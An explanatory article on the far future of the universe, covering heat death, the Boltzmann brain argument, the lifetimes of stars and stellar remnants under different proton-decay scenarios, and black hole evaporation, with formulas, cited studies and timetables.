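# Heat death and the far future of the universe: can ordinary observers last, or only those produced by fluctuations?

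## Entropy, free energy and the argument to be tested

The heat death of the universe is a possible final state in which no free energy remains, so no engine can run and nothing can live. The idea follows from the second law of thermodynamics, which says that the entropy of an isolated system almost never falls. In 1998 astronomers found strong evidence that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. If the cause is a cosmological constant, an energy of empty space whose density never changes, the stars will burn out, the black holes will evaporate, and what is left will settle into de Sitter space, an empty state that expands exponentially.

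That forecast leads to what cosmologists call the Boltzmann brain problem. De Sitter space has a very low but nonzero temperature, and things with a temperature usually fluctuate. Over a long enough time, fluctuations might assemble a working brain with a full set of false memories, and then others without end, whereas people and other evolved creatures stop appearing when the free energy runs out.

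### A box of gas

Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of a system's particles look the same on the large scale. In *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (2017), the physicist Sean Carroll takes the definition from the tombstone of Ludwig Boltzmann, a founder of statistical mechanics: S = k log W. Here S is the entropy, W is the number of these arrangements, and k is a constant that fixes the units.

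Suppose a partition divides an insulated box in half, with N gas molecules on the left and none on the right. When the partition is removed, each molecule has twice as much room, so W grows by a factor of 2^N and the entropy rises by Nk log 2. The gas spreads out because nearly all the arrangements available to it are spread-out ones. It can also return to the left half by chance. Ten molecules would all be there about one time in a thousand, but for a hundred the probability is below one in 10^30. In general, a drop of ΔS in entropy, measured in units of k, has a probability proportional to e^(-ΔS). The second law is therefore statistical, although for everyday amounts of gas it is almost certain to hold.

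Equilibrium is the large-scale state with the most arrangements, here a gas of even density and temperature throughout. As the gas approaches equilibrium, it loses free energy, the part of a system's energy that can still do work. If the partition were a sliding piston, the gas could push it across the box and lift a weight. One mole of gas (6 × 10^23 molecules), kept at room temperature, could do up to about 1,700 joules of work this way. When the partition is simply removed, the gas does no work. Its energy and temperature do not change, but it can no longer do those 1,700 joules of work. Free energy is F = E − TS, where E is the energy, T the temperature and S the entropy. Here E and T stay constant while S rises, so F falls.

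Life on Earth runs on free energy in this sense. It depends on the temperature difference between the Sun's surface, at about 5,800 kelvin, and the cold sky into which the planet radiates its waste heat.

Because of gravity, an evenly spread cloud of gas can be very far from equilibrium. If the cloud is heavy enough to collapse under its own gravity, it raises the total entropy by collapsing, heating up and radiating. This is why the smooth gas of the early universe had so much free energy available for stars.

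### What heat death means

Heat death is the state in which no free energy is left. It requires equilibrium but not absolute zero. The gas in the box is already in this state at 20 degrees Celsius, while an engine could still run in a universe a millionth of a degree above absolute zero, as long as one part of that universe was warmer than another.

The idea of heat death grew out of work on steam engines. In *On a Universal Tendency in Nature to the Dissipation of Mechanical Energy* (1852), William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, argued that heat flowing from a hot body to a cold one without driving a perfect engine wastes energy, though it does not destroy it. He estimated that even in the best engines at least three-quarters of the work spent on friction could not be recovered. From the same tendency he concluded that the Earth must, within a finite time, become unfit for human beings as they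 now are, unless something impossible under known laws intervened. Later that year the engineer William Rankine extended the argument to the universe, writing that all matter would reach one temperature, with "an end of all physical phænomena" (reprinted in the Vatican Observatory's *Beads Doom and the Multiverse 3*). Hermann von Helmholtz drew the same conclusion in an 1854 lecture and added that the human race could expect a long but not an endless existence. Thomson was more cautious about the universe than about the Earth. In 1862 he wrote that universal rest would follow if the universe were finite, but that he could not conceive of a limit to its matter.

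Expansion changes this picture because it keeps cooling the universe, so the temperature never settles. Adams and Laughlin (1996) therefore distinguished two kinds of heat death in *A Dying Universe*, a survey of the astrophysics of the far future. In classical heat death, the temperature is constant and the same everywhere, which a continually expanding universe avoids. In what they called cosmological heat death, entropy levels off within a region that expands with the universe, and nothing there can do any more work. They wrote before the discovery that the expansion is accelerating, and left open whether a universe with vacuum energy would end that way. A cosmological constant partly restores the classical picture, since de Sitter space has a horizon with a fixed temperature.

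### The expanding universe and its clock

Cosmologists describe the expansion by the scale factor, a(t), a number that grows in proportion to the distance between galaxies that gravity does not bind together. If it is 1 today, those distances will have doubled when it reaches 2. A comoving volume grows with the expansion, so it keeps the same matter while its size increases as a^3. *Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology* (2007) gives the example of the space occupied by a fixed set of galaxies and whatever particles they eventually decay into. Such a volume is useful for counting observers because it starts with a finite amount of matter, and therefore of fuel, even if space as a whole is infinite.

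As the universe expands, the density of matter falls as 1/a^3. The density of radiation falls as 1/a^4, because expansion also stretches its wavelength. The density of a cosmological constant stays the same. The expansion rate H is the fractional growth of distances per unit of time. It depends on the total density ρ, and in a spatially flat universe H^2 = 8πGρ/3, where G is Newton's gravitational constant. Dark energy, the general name for whatever drives the acceleration of the expansion, already makes up about 70 percent of ρ. If it is a cosmological constant, ρ and H approach constant values as everything else dilutes. Distances then grow exponentially, with a proportional to e^(Ht), and increase by a factor of e, about 2.72, every 17.5 billion years. Each such increase, called an e-fold, multiplies volumes by about 20.

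The times involved span such a wide range that Adams and Laughlin counted them in powers of ten. They defined η = log10(t / 1 year) and called each whole-number value of η a cosmological decade. The universe is 13.8 billion years old, so η is now about 10. The step from 13 to 14 takes 90 trillion years, more than six thousand times the universe's current age. They used this scale to divide the universe's history into five eras.

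| Era | Cosmological decades | What dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation-dominated | before 4 | Radiation holds most of the energy |
| Stelliferous | 6 to 14 | Nuclear fusion in stars |
| Degenerate | 15 to 37 | White dwarfs, brown dwarfs and neutron stars |
| Black hole | 38 to 100 | Evaporating black holes |
| Dark | after 100 | Photons, neutrinos, electrons and positrons |

The boundary at decade 37 assumes that protons decay, which no experiment has seen. Unlike the eras, the e-folds come at equal intervals of time. More than 5,000 of them pass before decade 14, so galaxies outside our own bound group will be out of reach long before the last ordinary stars fade. Carroll's rough condition for a Boltzmann brain problem is that the universe lasts much longer than 10^(10^66) years, or cosmological decade 10^66.

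### Two kinds of observer

An ordinary observer is one that evolved or was built in a universe whose entropy has been rising from a low value in the past. For example, natural selection shaped the brain of an astronomer on Earth, food grown with sunlight keeps it working, and she remembers a birthday party from twenty years ago because it happened.

A fluctuation observer, or Boltzmann brain, is an observer formed by a chance fluctuation in a system at equilibrium or in the vacuum. Deep in the de Sitter epoch, a few unusually energetic photons might collide and make particles of matter. If this happened many times in one small region, the particles could come together as a brain in the same state as the astronomer's. That brain would have the memory of the party, but no party would have taken place. Carroll gives the example of a photograph of such a party, which can fluctuate into existence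 without a party having done so twenty years earlier.

The name "Boltzmann brain" comes from Boltzmann's suggestion in the 1890s that the visible world might itself be a fluctuation in a universe otherwise at equilibrium. The name is slightly misleading, because the class also includes a whole person in a furnished room, or a planet full of people, though larger departures from equilibrium are exponentially rarer.

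### The five premises

The argument that we are probably fluctuation observers ourselves rests on five premises.

1. Dark energy is a true cosmological constant, so the future is de Sitter space.
2. Ordinary observers there run out of free energy, so the number that ever live in a given comoving volume is finite.
3. De Sitter space produces fluctuation observers at a rate above zero.
4. The de Sitter epoch lasts long enough for fluctuation observers to outnumber ordinary ones.
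5. We should reason as if we were typical of all the observers who have our experiences.

From these it follows that we are almost surely fluctuation observers.

The finite number in premise 2 may be enormous. *Dark Energy* (2011), a review of the field, explains that the number is limited because the matter in a comoving volume will eventually use up the entropy difference that observers depend on. Carroll puts the total for a region like the observable universe between 10^11, roughly the number of people who have lived on Earth, and 10^124. The upper figure assumes 10^100 observers for each of 10^24 stars, to allow for conscious beings inside computer simulations. The difference between the two figures hardly matters for this argument.

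The number of ordinary observers hardly matters, because it is finite and the number of fluctuation observers keeps growing. *Boltzmann brains and the scale-factor cutoff measure of the multiverse* (2008) compares the two, with the fluctuation observers increasing roughly as the volume, e^(3Ht). If Γ is the number of fluctuation observers that form per unit of volume and time, and V is the size of the comoving volume when exponential expansion begins, the total by time t is about ΓVe^(3Ht)/(3H). This eventually passes any finite number, however small Γ is. If Γ is e^(-B) for some very large B, fluctuation observers outnumber ordinary ones after roughly B/3 e-folds.

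The wait is far longer if we count only inside a causal patch, the region that can send signals to a given observer and receive signals from them. In de Sitter space that region has a fixed size, so the total grows only in proportion to time, and the crossing takes a time of order e^B. Carroll's figure of 10^(10^66) years is a wait of this length. Both waits are finite, so an eternal de Sitter epoch outlasts them.

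Premise 5 is limited to observers "who have our experiences" because a critic could otherwise reply that most fluctuation observers are bare brains in a void, while we have arms, legs and telescopes. But a fluctuation can also produce a person with arms, a telescope and a memory of having used it. Such fluctuations are much rarer, which lowers Γ and lengthens the wait without changing the outcome. Among observers with exactly our experiences, the number of ordinary ones is finite, while the number produced by fluctuations grows without limit. Under Premise 5, the probability of being ordinary equals the ordinary share of the total, so it goes to zero as the total grows.

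Hardly anyone accepts the conclusion. Most physicists infer instead that some premise is false, so a cosmological model in which all five hold needs repair. Carroll thinks we can't justify this just by saying that we are plainly not fluctuation observers, since fluctuation observers with our experiences would find it just as plain. His justification is that if we were fluctuations, our knowledge of physics would also be a product of chance, including the astronomy that led us to the conclusion. Nobody can therefore hold the conclusion and also have good grounds for it. Carroll calls a theory with this defect cognitively unstable, and *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes the problem similarly, as a chain of reasoning that undermines itself.

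Model builders treat the problem of observers produced by fluctuations as a practical constraint. *Toward a Phenomenologically Acceptable Quantum Cyclic Universe* (2026), for example, proposes a universe that expands and recollapses periodically, and calculates the period needed to keep ordinary observers in the majority.

Those who agree that a premise must be dropped still disagree about which one. The physicist Don Page would drop the fourth and suppose that our vacuum decays before fluctuation observers outnumber ordinary ones, though he found this only the least unattractive option. Carroll and two colleagues have questioned the third, arguing that nothing really happens in the quantum vacuum of de Sitter space. *Disentangling the Cosmic/Comoving Duality* (2025) disputes the count, finding that it heavily favours ordinary observers in a comoving description. *Understanding Generalization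 Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that having too many Boltzmann brains is no reason to reject a model, because, given a suitable prior, observers who knew their universe was full of them would still take themselves to be ordinary.

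## The stellar epoch and the remains of stars

Whether ordinary observers must run out of free energy depends first on how much matter gravity has gathered into stars and how long that matter lasts. This gathering is nearly over, but stars will keep shining for thousands of times the present age of the universe. Their burnt-out remains will last far longer, though how much longer depends on whether protons decay.

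### Why structures stop growing

The density of the early universe varied from place to place by only about one part in 100,000. A region slightly denser than average pulls harder on its own matter, so it expands more slowly than its surroundings and the difference in density grows. Eventually the region stops expanding, collapses and settles into a halo, a cloud made mostly of dark matter. Gas sinks to the middle of the halo, cools and forms a galaxy. Groups and clusters of galaxies arose as halos merged.

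A cosmological constant works against this process. In *Future Evolution of Cosmic Structure in an Accelerating Universe*, Busha, Adams and colleagues (2003) follow a shell of matter at a distance r from the centre of a mass M, using the energy equation v²/2 − GM/r − ΩH²r²/2 = E. Here v is the shell's speed, H is the present expansion rate and Ω is dark energy's share of the total density, about 0.7. The second term represents gravity, which weakens with distance, and the third represents the repulsion of dark energy, which strengthens with distance. Any shell with negative energy would fall back if the third term were absent, but because repulsion exceeds gravity at large distances, a shell that gets far enough out never returns. A region still expanding with the rest of the universe today will collapse only if it is already nearly 19 times as dense as the average for matter.

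Busha and colleagues also derived that an object needs a mass of at least 3 × 10^12 r^3 suns to hold on to a small body r megaparsecs away (a megaparsec is 3.26 million light-years). The Milky Way, at about 10^12 suns, can hold what lies within some 2.3 million light-years. The Virgo cluster, the nearest large cluster, is 16 megaparsecs away and would need about 10^16 suns to hold us, but it has roughly a hundredth of that. A single star in intergalactic space could keep companions within about 180 light-years.

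Nagamine and Loeb reached the same conclusion about Virgo using a simulation in *Future Evolution of Nearby Large-Scale Structure* (2003). They started from a map of matter fitted to the observed positions of nearby galaxies and ran it forward 84 billion years, by which time cosmic distances had grown 166-fold. The Local Group, which consists of the Milky Way, Andromeda and their smaller neighbours, is now falling towards Virgo. In the simulation, the expansion of the universe overtakes this motion and carries the two apart. Nearly all the remaining growth of structure happens within 30 billion years, and mergers are very rare after that.

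Virgo will be the last cluster to leave our view. About 88 billion years from now it will cross the event horizon, beyond which light can never reach us. Its image will fade while appearing frozen at the moment of crossing. Nagamine and Loeb expected only one massive galaxy to remain within the horizon, formed by the merger of the Milky Way and Andromeda. The date of that merger now seems less certain, because in 2025 Till Sawala and colleagues put the chance of it happening within the next ten billion years at only about one half. Adams and Laughlin expected the whole Local Group to merge within 10^11 to 10^12 years even if the first encounter is a miss, because orbiting galaxies lose energy to friction with the matter around them.

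In the long run, cosmic structures stop growing mainly because the universe contains so little matter, though acceleration also contributes. *The Future of the Local Large Scale Structure* (2007) compared universes with different contents and found that large structures evolve in much the same way in comoving coordinates, which expand with the universe. *Future Evolution of Bound Superclusters in an Accelerating Universe* (2008) reports that several independent simulations agree that the masses of bound objects hardly change after the present. Even if dark energy turned out to vary, our group of galaxies would probably still stop growing, although its neighbours might stay in view.

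### How long stars last

Adams and Laughlin approximate the lifetime of a hydrogen-fusing star as 10^10 years × M^(−α), where M is the star's mass in suns and α is between 3 and 4 for small stars. Small stars outlive large ones because a star's fuel supply grows only in proportion to its mass, while its burning rate rises much faster. A star like the Sun lasts about ten billion years. A star of 0.1 suns has a tenth of the fuel, but with α = 3 it lasts a thousand times as long, or ten trillion years. With α = 4 it lasts a hundred trillion.

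Such small, dim stars, called red dwarfs, are also the most common kind. About 80 percent of all the stars ever formed have barely begun to age.

The Sun will swell into a red giant and shed about half of its mass. The Earth may survive this, since its orbit widens as the Sun gets lighter. If the Sun keeps more of its mass than the best estimates suggest, its outer layers will reach the Earth and friction will drag the planet inwards within about 50 years. The Sun's remnant will be a white dwarf, a dense object about the size of the Earth that no longer fuses anything. It resists its own gravity through degeneracy pressure, which arises because no two electrons can occupy the same quantum state. This pressure does not require heat, so a white dwarf can cool indefinitely without collapsing.

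In a red dwarf of less than about 0.25 solar masses, currents of hot gas stir the whole star, so it can burn nearly all of its hydrogen, whereas the Sun can use only what is in its core. Adams and Laughlin modeled a star of 0.08 solar masses, close to the smallest that can fuse hydrogen, and found that stars of up to about 0.2 solar masses evolve in essentially the same way. The 0.08-solar-mass star starts with about a ten-thousandth of the Sun's luminosity and brightens over trillions of years. As hydrogen runs short, it contracts, becomes ten times as luminous and more than doubles its surface temperature. After about 11 trillion years it is 90 percent helium. The last hydrogen then burns in a thin shell around the core until the shell can no longer supply enough energy. The star never reaches the roughly 100 million degrees needed to fuse helium, so it too shrinks, cools and becomes a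 white dwarf, in this case one made almost entirely of helium.

Galaxies stay luminous for a long time because red dwarfs brighten late in their lives. Roughly a trillion years from now, a star of 0.2 solar masses will for a time have about the size and luminosity of the present Sun. A galaxy of ageing red dwarfs will then still shine as brightly as some ten billion suns.

### The last ordinary stars

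A typical spiral galaxy has about 10^10 suns' worth of gas for making new stars, and at present rates would use it up in 5 to 15 billion years. But star formation slows as the gas thins out. If the rate stays proportional to the remaining gas, the amount falls exponentially, and dropping from 10^10 suns to one takes ln(10^10), or about 23, times as long as using up the gas at present rates. That is between 120 and 350 billion years. Dying stars return some of their gas, which lengthens this time by a factor of three or four, and fresh gas falling in from outside may add another factor of up to two. Star formation may also slow faster than the gas disappears. Adams and Laughlin therefore put the end of ordinary star formation between 10^12 and 10^14 years. They note that it could come sooner, because star formation may stop entirely once the gas becomes thin enough.

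The last generations of stars will differ from today's because earlier ones will have enriched the gas with heavy elements. This enrichment lengthens stars' lives up to a point and then shortens them. It may also let objects half as massive as the smallest present-day stars sustain fusion. Clouds of ice would insulate these objects, and their surfaces would be near the freezing point of water.

The latest date for star formation happens to be close to the lifetime of the smallest stars, so the last red dwarfs burn out at about the time new stars stop forming. This gives the stelliferous era a fairly sharp end at 10^14 years.

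### What is left, and how galaxies come apart

Adams and Laughlin estimate that white dwarfs will make up 55 percent of the remaining objects by number and 88 percent by mass. Another 45 percent by number will be brown dwarfs, balls of gas with less than 0.08 times the Sun's mass that never fused ordinary hydrogen. About a quarter of one percent will be neutron stars, the collapsed cores of stars that began with more than about eight times the Sun's mass. Adams and Laughlin count every very massive star as a future neutron star. Some leave black holes instead, but the correction is small because very massive stars are rare.

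Brown dwarfs still contain their hydrogen, so if two collide and merge into an object above 0.08 solar masses, it begins to shine as a red dwarf. In a galaxy with 10^11 brown dwarfs, this happens about once every hundred billion years. Each new star lasts roughly 25 trillion years, so about a hundred will be shining at any one time. White dwarfs also collide, and perhaps once in a trillion years a colliding pair is heavy enough to explode as a supernova.

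Dark matter might also keep white dwarfs warm. If it consists of heavy particles that interact only through gravity and the weak nuclear force, white dwarfs would capture these particles, which would annihilate one another inside the stars. This would keep the surface of each star at about 63 kelvin until the supply of particles ran out after some 10^25 years. A galaxy of such stars would give off about as much power as the Sun does now, mostly as infrared light. Nobody has detected the particles, so this source of heat may not exist.

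Meanwhile the galaxy loses its stars. When two stars pass each other, their gravity transfers energy between them. Over many encounters, some stars gain enough speed to escape the galaxy, while those that lose energy sink towards the centre. Adams and Laughlin find that in a galaxy of 10^11 stars moving at 40 kilometres per second in a region 10 kiloparsecs (33,000 light-years) across, most of the stars escape in about 10^19 years. Planets are separated from their stars much sooner, because a passing star disrupts an orbit the size of the Earth's after about 10^15 years.

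Gravitational waves instead drain energy from orbits and bring stars inwards, but this takes about 10^24 years for a whole galaxy, and most stars have escaped by then. Between 1 and 10 percent of the galaxy ends up in the central black hole, which grows to between 10^9 and 10^10 solar masses and eventually evaporates. The expansion of the universe then separates the escaped remnants, except for companions that are still bound to each other. Caplan (2020), in *Black Dwarf Supernova in the Far Future*, estimates that once remnants are free of one another's gravity, they pass beyond each other's horizons in a time comparable to the present age of the universe.

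### If protons decay

The permanence of ordinary matter depends on the stability of the proton, the lightest of the particles called baryons. Grand unified theories, which treat the strong, weak and electromagnetic forces as one force at very high energies, predict that protons are slightly unstable. A very heavy particle, X, would let a proton turn into lighter particles such as a positron (the electron's antiparticle) and a pion. In the simplest versions, the proton's lifetime is about 10^37 years × (m/10^16)^4, where m is the mass of X in billions of electronvolts. Nobody knows m, and doubling it makes the lifetime sixteen times longer.

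Experiments search for proton decay by monitoring a great many protons at once. When Adams and Laughlin wrote, such experiments had set a lower limit of about 10^32 years on the proton's lifetime. The Super-Kamiokande experiment in Japan, which monitors a tank of 50,000 tonnes of water, has since detected no decays. In 2020 its researchers raised the limit to 2.4 × 10^34 years for decay into a positron and a neutral pion. The figure of 10^37 years that Adams and Laughlin took as representative is consistent with this limit.

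On that assumption, proton decay heats a white dwarf from within. The pion from each decay breaks up into gamma rays, and the positron annihilates with an electron to make more. The star absorbs these and radiates the energy away as heat. Its output is only about 400 watts, and its surface is at 0.06 kelvin, still much warmer than the sky around it.

The white dwarf's mass falls exponentially. Lighter white dwarfs are larger, so the star expands as it loses mass. Its nuclei lose protons and neutrons one by one, so a star that began as carbon becomes mostly helium and then hydrogen. At about a thousandth of a solar mass, roughly the mass of Jupiter, degeneracy pressure no longer supports it and it becomes a ball of frozen hydrogen. At 10^24 grams, about a seventieth of the Moon's mass, it is transparent to its own heat, and Adams and Laughlin no longer count it as a star.

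A star that falls from one solar mass to 10^24 grams keeps only about one part in two billion of its mass. This loss takes ln(2 × 10^9), or about 21, proton lifetimes. If the proton lifetime is 10^37 years, white dwarfs are gone after 2 × 10^38 years. If protons decay mainly into a positron and a neutral pion, the present lower limit on their lifetime means that white dwarfs will last at least 5 × 10^35 years. Neutron stars dissolve similarly, but after 2.7 proton lifetimes they are too light to keep their neutrons packed together and come to resemble white dwarfs.

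Some theories forbid this kind of decay but allow slower ones. Two neighbouring protons or neutrons might destroy each other, which would give them a lifetime of perhaps 10^101 years. Quantum gravity might let a proton decay through a short-lived microscopic black hole, with estimated lifetimes of 10^46 to 10^169 years. Adams and Laughlin thought it likely that protons decay somehow within 10^200 years.

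### If protons are stable

White dwarfs would change even if protons never decayed. Nuclei repel each other electrically, but quantum tunnelling occasionally lets them fuse, even near absolute zero. Iron is close to the most tightly bound form of nuclear matter, so given enough time, tunnelling should turn everything into iron.

In *Time Without End* (1979), the physicist Freeman Dyson estimated how long nuclei would take to fuse by tunnelling. In Caplan's summary of the method, the wait is e^S × 10^(−25) seconds, where S is roughly 30 A^(1/2) Z^(5/6), and A and Z are the mass number and charge of the nucleus produced. When two silicon nuclei fuse, A is 56 and Z is 28, which makes S about 3,600 and the wait about 10^1500 years. Dyson also estimated that the iron could tunnel into a black hole or a neutron star after between 10^(10^26) and 10^(10^76) years, depending on how small a black hole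 can be.

Caplan found that the heaviest white dwarfs, by then cold "black dwarfs", would explode before turning entirely to iron. A white dwarf can support itself only up to a mass of about 1.44 × (2Y)^2 solar masses, where Y is the number of electrons per proton or neutron. For carbon, oxygen or silicon, Y is 0.5, so the limit is 1.44 solar masses. But silicon fuses into nickel, which decays to iron by emitting positrons, and each positron annihilates an electron. In iron, Y is only 0.464, which lowers the limit to about 1.24 solar masses. As iron builds up in the core, the limit drops below the star's mass, and the core collapses, causing a supernova.

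The pace depends strongly on density. Caplan calculated that the heaviest black dwarfs, at 1.35 solar masses, explode after about 10^1100 years, and those of 1.24 solar masses after about 10^1600. The lightest that can explode, at 1.16 solar masses, would take up to 10^32000 years, because they must turn to iron all the way out to the surface. Caplan warns that the method may fail at the low densities near the surface, so even the exponents are rough. About 10^21 stars, or one percent of those in the observable universe, would explode this way. Black dwarfs too light to explode would remain as cold iron.

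All this requires protons to last much longer than the 10^200 years within which Adams and Laughlin expected them to decay. Any of the slower decays described above would destroy the black dwarfs long before the first explosion.

### A disputed shortcut

More recently, Falcke, Wondrak and van Suijlekom (2024), in *An upper limit to the lifetime of stellar remnants*, proposed that the remnants would evaporate even without either process. Their argument starts from an analogy with the Schwinger effect. Empty space constantly produces pairs of short-lived "virtual" particles, and a strong electric field can pull a pair apart so that both become real. They argue that the curvature of space around any massive body can do the same, with the energy coming from the body. Black holes are already thought to evaporate, and by this argument neutron stars and white dwarfs would too, even though they have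 no horizon.

A body's lifetime is then proportional to ρ^(−3/2), where ρ is its average density. Neutron stars would last about 10^68 years, white dwarfs about 10^78, and the Moon 3 × 10^89. These times are far shorter than Caplan's, but much longer than white dwarfs would last if protons lived for 10^37 years. Falcke and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how a single proton would disappear, since each pair carries away much less energy than a proton contains. They suggest that many small losses might add up and trigger a decay.

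The calculation rests on a formula that the same three physicists published in 2023. Critics soon tested it on cases with known answers. Ferreiro, Navarro-Salas and Pla (2023), in *Comment on "Gravitational Pair Production and Black Hole Evaporation"*, applied it to a purely magnetic field, which creates no particles, and found that it gives a probability greater than one that the vacuum stays empty. They also pointed out that it predicts particles in an expanding universe for certain massless fields, such as light, for which the exact answer is zero. Hertzberg and Loeb (2023), in *Inconsistency with De Sitter Spacetime in a New Approach*, applied the method to de Sitter space and got a temperature about 4.3 times the accepted value and about 52 times too many particles.

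Wondrak, van Suijlekom and Falcke (2023) argued in their *Reply* that Ferreiro and colleagues had mistaken the formula for the first term of a series, and that magnetic fields are a special case because they send virtual particles along more complicated paths. They also restricted the formula to situations that do not change with time. Ferreiro and colleagues responded that de Sitter space meets this condition, and that the formula gives an impossible negative rate there for the same massless fields.

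A broader objection comes from *Nonlocal effective action and particle creation in D dimensions* (Boasso, Franchino Viñas and Mazzitelli, 2024), which calculates the rate at which weak gravitational fields create particles. Only the parts of a field that oscillate fast enough contribute, much as a photon needs a minimum energy to make an electron and a positron. A pulsating star can therefore create particles, but the field of a star at rest has no oscillating part and creates none. Static fields are an exception if they make the quantum vacuum unstable, as a static electric field does. The Schwinger effect depends on such an instability, and the proposal's analogy with it is weaker because Falcke and colleagues have not shown that one exists around an ordinary star. Unless they can, the dates of 10^68 and 10^78 years have little support.

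### A timetable up to the loss of the remnants

| Years from now | Event | How secure |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^10 | Large structures stop growing | Secure; independent simulations agree |
| 9 × 10^10 | The Virgo cluster leaves view | Secure if dark energy is constant |
| 10^13 to 10^14 | The smallest present-day stars burn out | Secure to about a factor of ten |
| 10^12 to 10^14 | Ordinary star formation ends | Fairly secure; the gas supply is uncertain |
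| 10^19 to 10^20 | The galaxy loses most of its stars | Fairly secure; known physics, simplified model |
| 5 × 10^35 or later; 2 × 10^38 for a proton lifetime of 10^37 years | White dwarfs dissolve | Speculative; no one has seen a proton decay |
| 10^68 and 10^78 | Neutron stars and white dwarfs evaporate by pair production | Disputed and probably wrong |
| 10^1100 to 10^32000 | Black dwarfs explode | Only if protons are stable; exponents rough |

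## Black holes: growth, cooling and evaporation

If protons decay, black holes will be the last large objects in the universe. The biggest are at the centres of galaxies, where they grow by taking in gas and stars, and they will last for 10^100 years or more. Over that time they will turn their mass into radiation, which makes them the last large natural source of free energy.

### Hawking radiation

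The horizon of a black hole has a radius of about 3 kilometres for each solar mass, and nothing that crosses it can get out, not even light. Physicists therefore assumed that a black hole could only grow, until Stephen Hawking calculated in 1974 that it also emits particles.

Page (2004), in *Hawking Radiation and Black Hole Thermodynamics*, recalls how unexpected this was. Yakov Zel'dovich had already predicted that a rotating hole would radiate away its spin. Hawking wanted a firmer derivation, so he followed quantum fields through the collapse that forms a hole. He found a steady emission that continued after the hole had settled down, even without rotation. At first he suspected that it came from the perfect spherical symmetry he had assumed, but an irregular collapse gave the same answer. What probably convinced him was that the emission matched that of an ordinary hot body with a temperature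 of

T = ħc^3/(8πGMk), or about 6 × 10^-8 kelvin divided by the mass in suns.

Here M is the hole's mass, c the speed of light and ħ Planck's constant divided by 2π. According to the memoir *Stephen William Hawking* (2020), Hawking first described the process in terms of pairs of virtual particles that appear just outside the horizon. In this picture, one particle falls in and the other escapes, carrying away energy that comes from the hole's mass.

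A black hole's temperature falls as its mass rises because its entropy, S = 4πkGM^2/(ħc), grows as the square of the mass. Temperature is the energy needed to add one unit of entropy. The same added energy gives a heavy hole more entropy than a light one, so the heavy hole is colder. A black hole therefore gets hotter as it loses energy, unlike a cup of coffee.

Nobody has observed Hawking radiation from an astrophysical black hole. A black hole of one solar mass should emit about 10^-28 watts, far too little to detect. The case for the radiation is theoretical, but Page lists several derivations that use different methods and agree.

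### How long a hole lasts

A hot body radiates power in proportion to its surface area and the fourth power of its temperature. A black hole of mass M has an area proportional to M^2 and a temperature proportional to 1/M, so its power is proportional to 1/M^2. If the mass shrinks at a rate α/M^2, with α constant, the lifetime is M^3/(3α). A hole twice as heavy therefore lasts eight times as long, and any hole spends seven-eighths of its life losing the first half of its mass.

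The value of α depends on which particles the hole emits. *Compact objects and dark matter dynamics in astroparticle physics* (2024) assumes that it emits only photons, and gives a lifetime of 2.1 × 10^67 years for one solar mass, the result for a perfect black body the size of the horizon. Page (2013), in *Time Dependence of Hawking Radiation Entropy*, gets 1.16 × 10^67 years from emission rates he computed in 1976, which account for how well a hole absorbs each kind of particle. At these rates, photons escape about 1.6 times as fast as from the perfect black body, and gravitons, the quanta of gravitational waves, add about another tenth. The 1976 rates are still a standard check. *Hawking Radiation from the Dymnikova Regular Black Hole* (2026), for example, compares its results with them.

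Neutrinos could affect the lifetime more than this small correction does. In 1976 physicists thought neutrinos were massless, and three massless types would cut the lifetime to about 1.5 × 10^66 years. But a hole emits hardly any particles whose rest energy is well above kT, which for a solar-mass hole is about 5 × 10^-12 electronvolts. Experiments have since shown that at least two of the three types have masses of at least about 0.009 electronvolts, so large holes emit almost none of them. If the third type is massless, the lifetime would be about 4 × 10^66 years.

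Adams and Laughlin give evaporation times of 10^83 years for a black hole of a million solar masses and 10^98 years for one of 10^11 solar masses. Their figures imply that the hole emits about a hundred kinds of particle states, which is appropriate for a small, very hot hole. Page's emission rates are better for large holes, and they give longer times of 10^85 and 10^100 years.

Even a perfect calculation could not predict exactly when a black hole will finish evaporating, because it emits particles at random. Page estimates that identical solar-mass black holes would finish about 10^25 years apart.

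### When a hole starts to shrink

A black hole loses mass only if its surroundings are colder than it is. Otherwise, as Dong and Stojkovic (2016) explain in *Gravity can significantly modify classical and quantum Poincaré recurrence theorems*, it absorbs more than it emits. Growth makes it colder still, so it keeps growing.

Every known black hole now absorbs more energy than it emits. The cosmic microwave background, radiation left over from the early universe, has a temperature of 2.7 kelvin, about 44 million times that of a black hole with the Sun's mass. A black hole of that mass absorbs roughly 2,000 watts from the background, about 10^31 times what it emits.

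The temperature of the background radiation falls in inverse proportion to the expansion of the universe, so distances must grow 44-million-fold before the radiation is colder than a black hole with the mass of the sun. That is 17.6 e-folds (the natural logarithm of 44 million), which take about 300 billion years at 17.5 billion years each. A hole of 10^11 solar masses is 10^11 times colder, which adds 25 e-folds and brings the wait to about 750 billion years.

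These are the earliest possible dates. Adams and Laughlin point out that after several trillion years the microwave background will be negligible compared with radiation from other sources, including stars and decaying protons. A central black hole will also keep absorbing stars until its galaxy disperses. But even a delay of 10^24 years, the time gravitational waves need to shrink the orbits in a galaxy, is negligible beside a lifetime of 10^100 years.

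Egan and Lineweaver (2009), in *A Larger Estimate of the Entropy of the Universe*, allow for a few black holes that eventually reach about 10^12 solar masses. These would last beyond 10^100 years, when Adams and Laughlin end the black hole era.

| Mass in suns | Temperature (kelvin) | Microwave background is colder after | Lifetime (years) | Power (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 × 10^-8 | 300 billion years | 10^67 | 2 × 10^-28 |
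| 4 million (the Milky Way's central hole) | 2 × 10^-14 | 570 billion years | 7 × 10^86 | 10^-41 |
| 10^11 | 6 × 10^-19 | 750 billion years | 10^100 | 2 × 10^-50 |
| 10^12 | 6 × 10^-20 | 790 billion years | 10^103 | 2 × 10^-52 |

### The last stage

Once a black hole begins to shrink, it loses mass ever faster, because a lighter hole is hotter and radiates faster. For most of its life it emits only photons and gravitons. When its thermal energy, kT, approaches the rest energy of an electron, it also starts to emit electrons and positrons, and later muons and heavier particles, as *Primordial black hole constraints with Hawking radiation* (2022) describes. *Do Evaporating Black Holes Form Photospheres?* (2007) counts between 40 and 100 kinds of particle states at energies from 0.3 billion to 100 billion electronvolts.

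If there are a hundred such states, a black hole has about 1,300 tonnes of mass left one second before it finishes evaporating. Turning that mass into radiation releases about 10^23 joules, as much energy as the Sun emits in a third of a millisecond.

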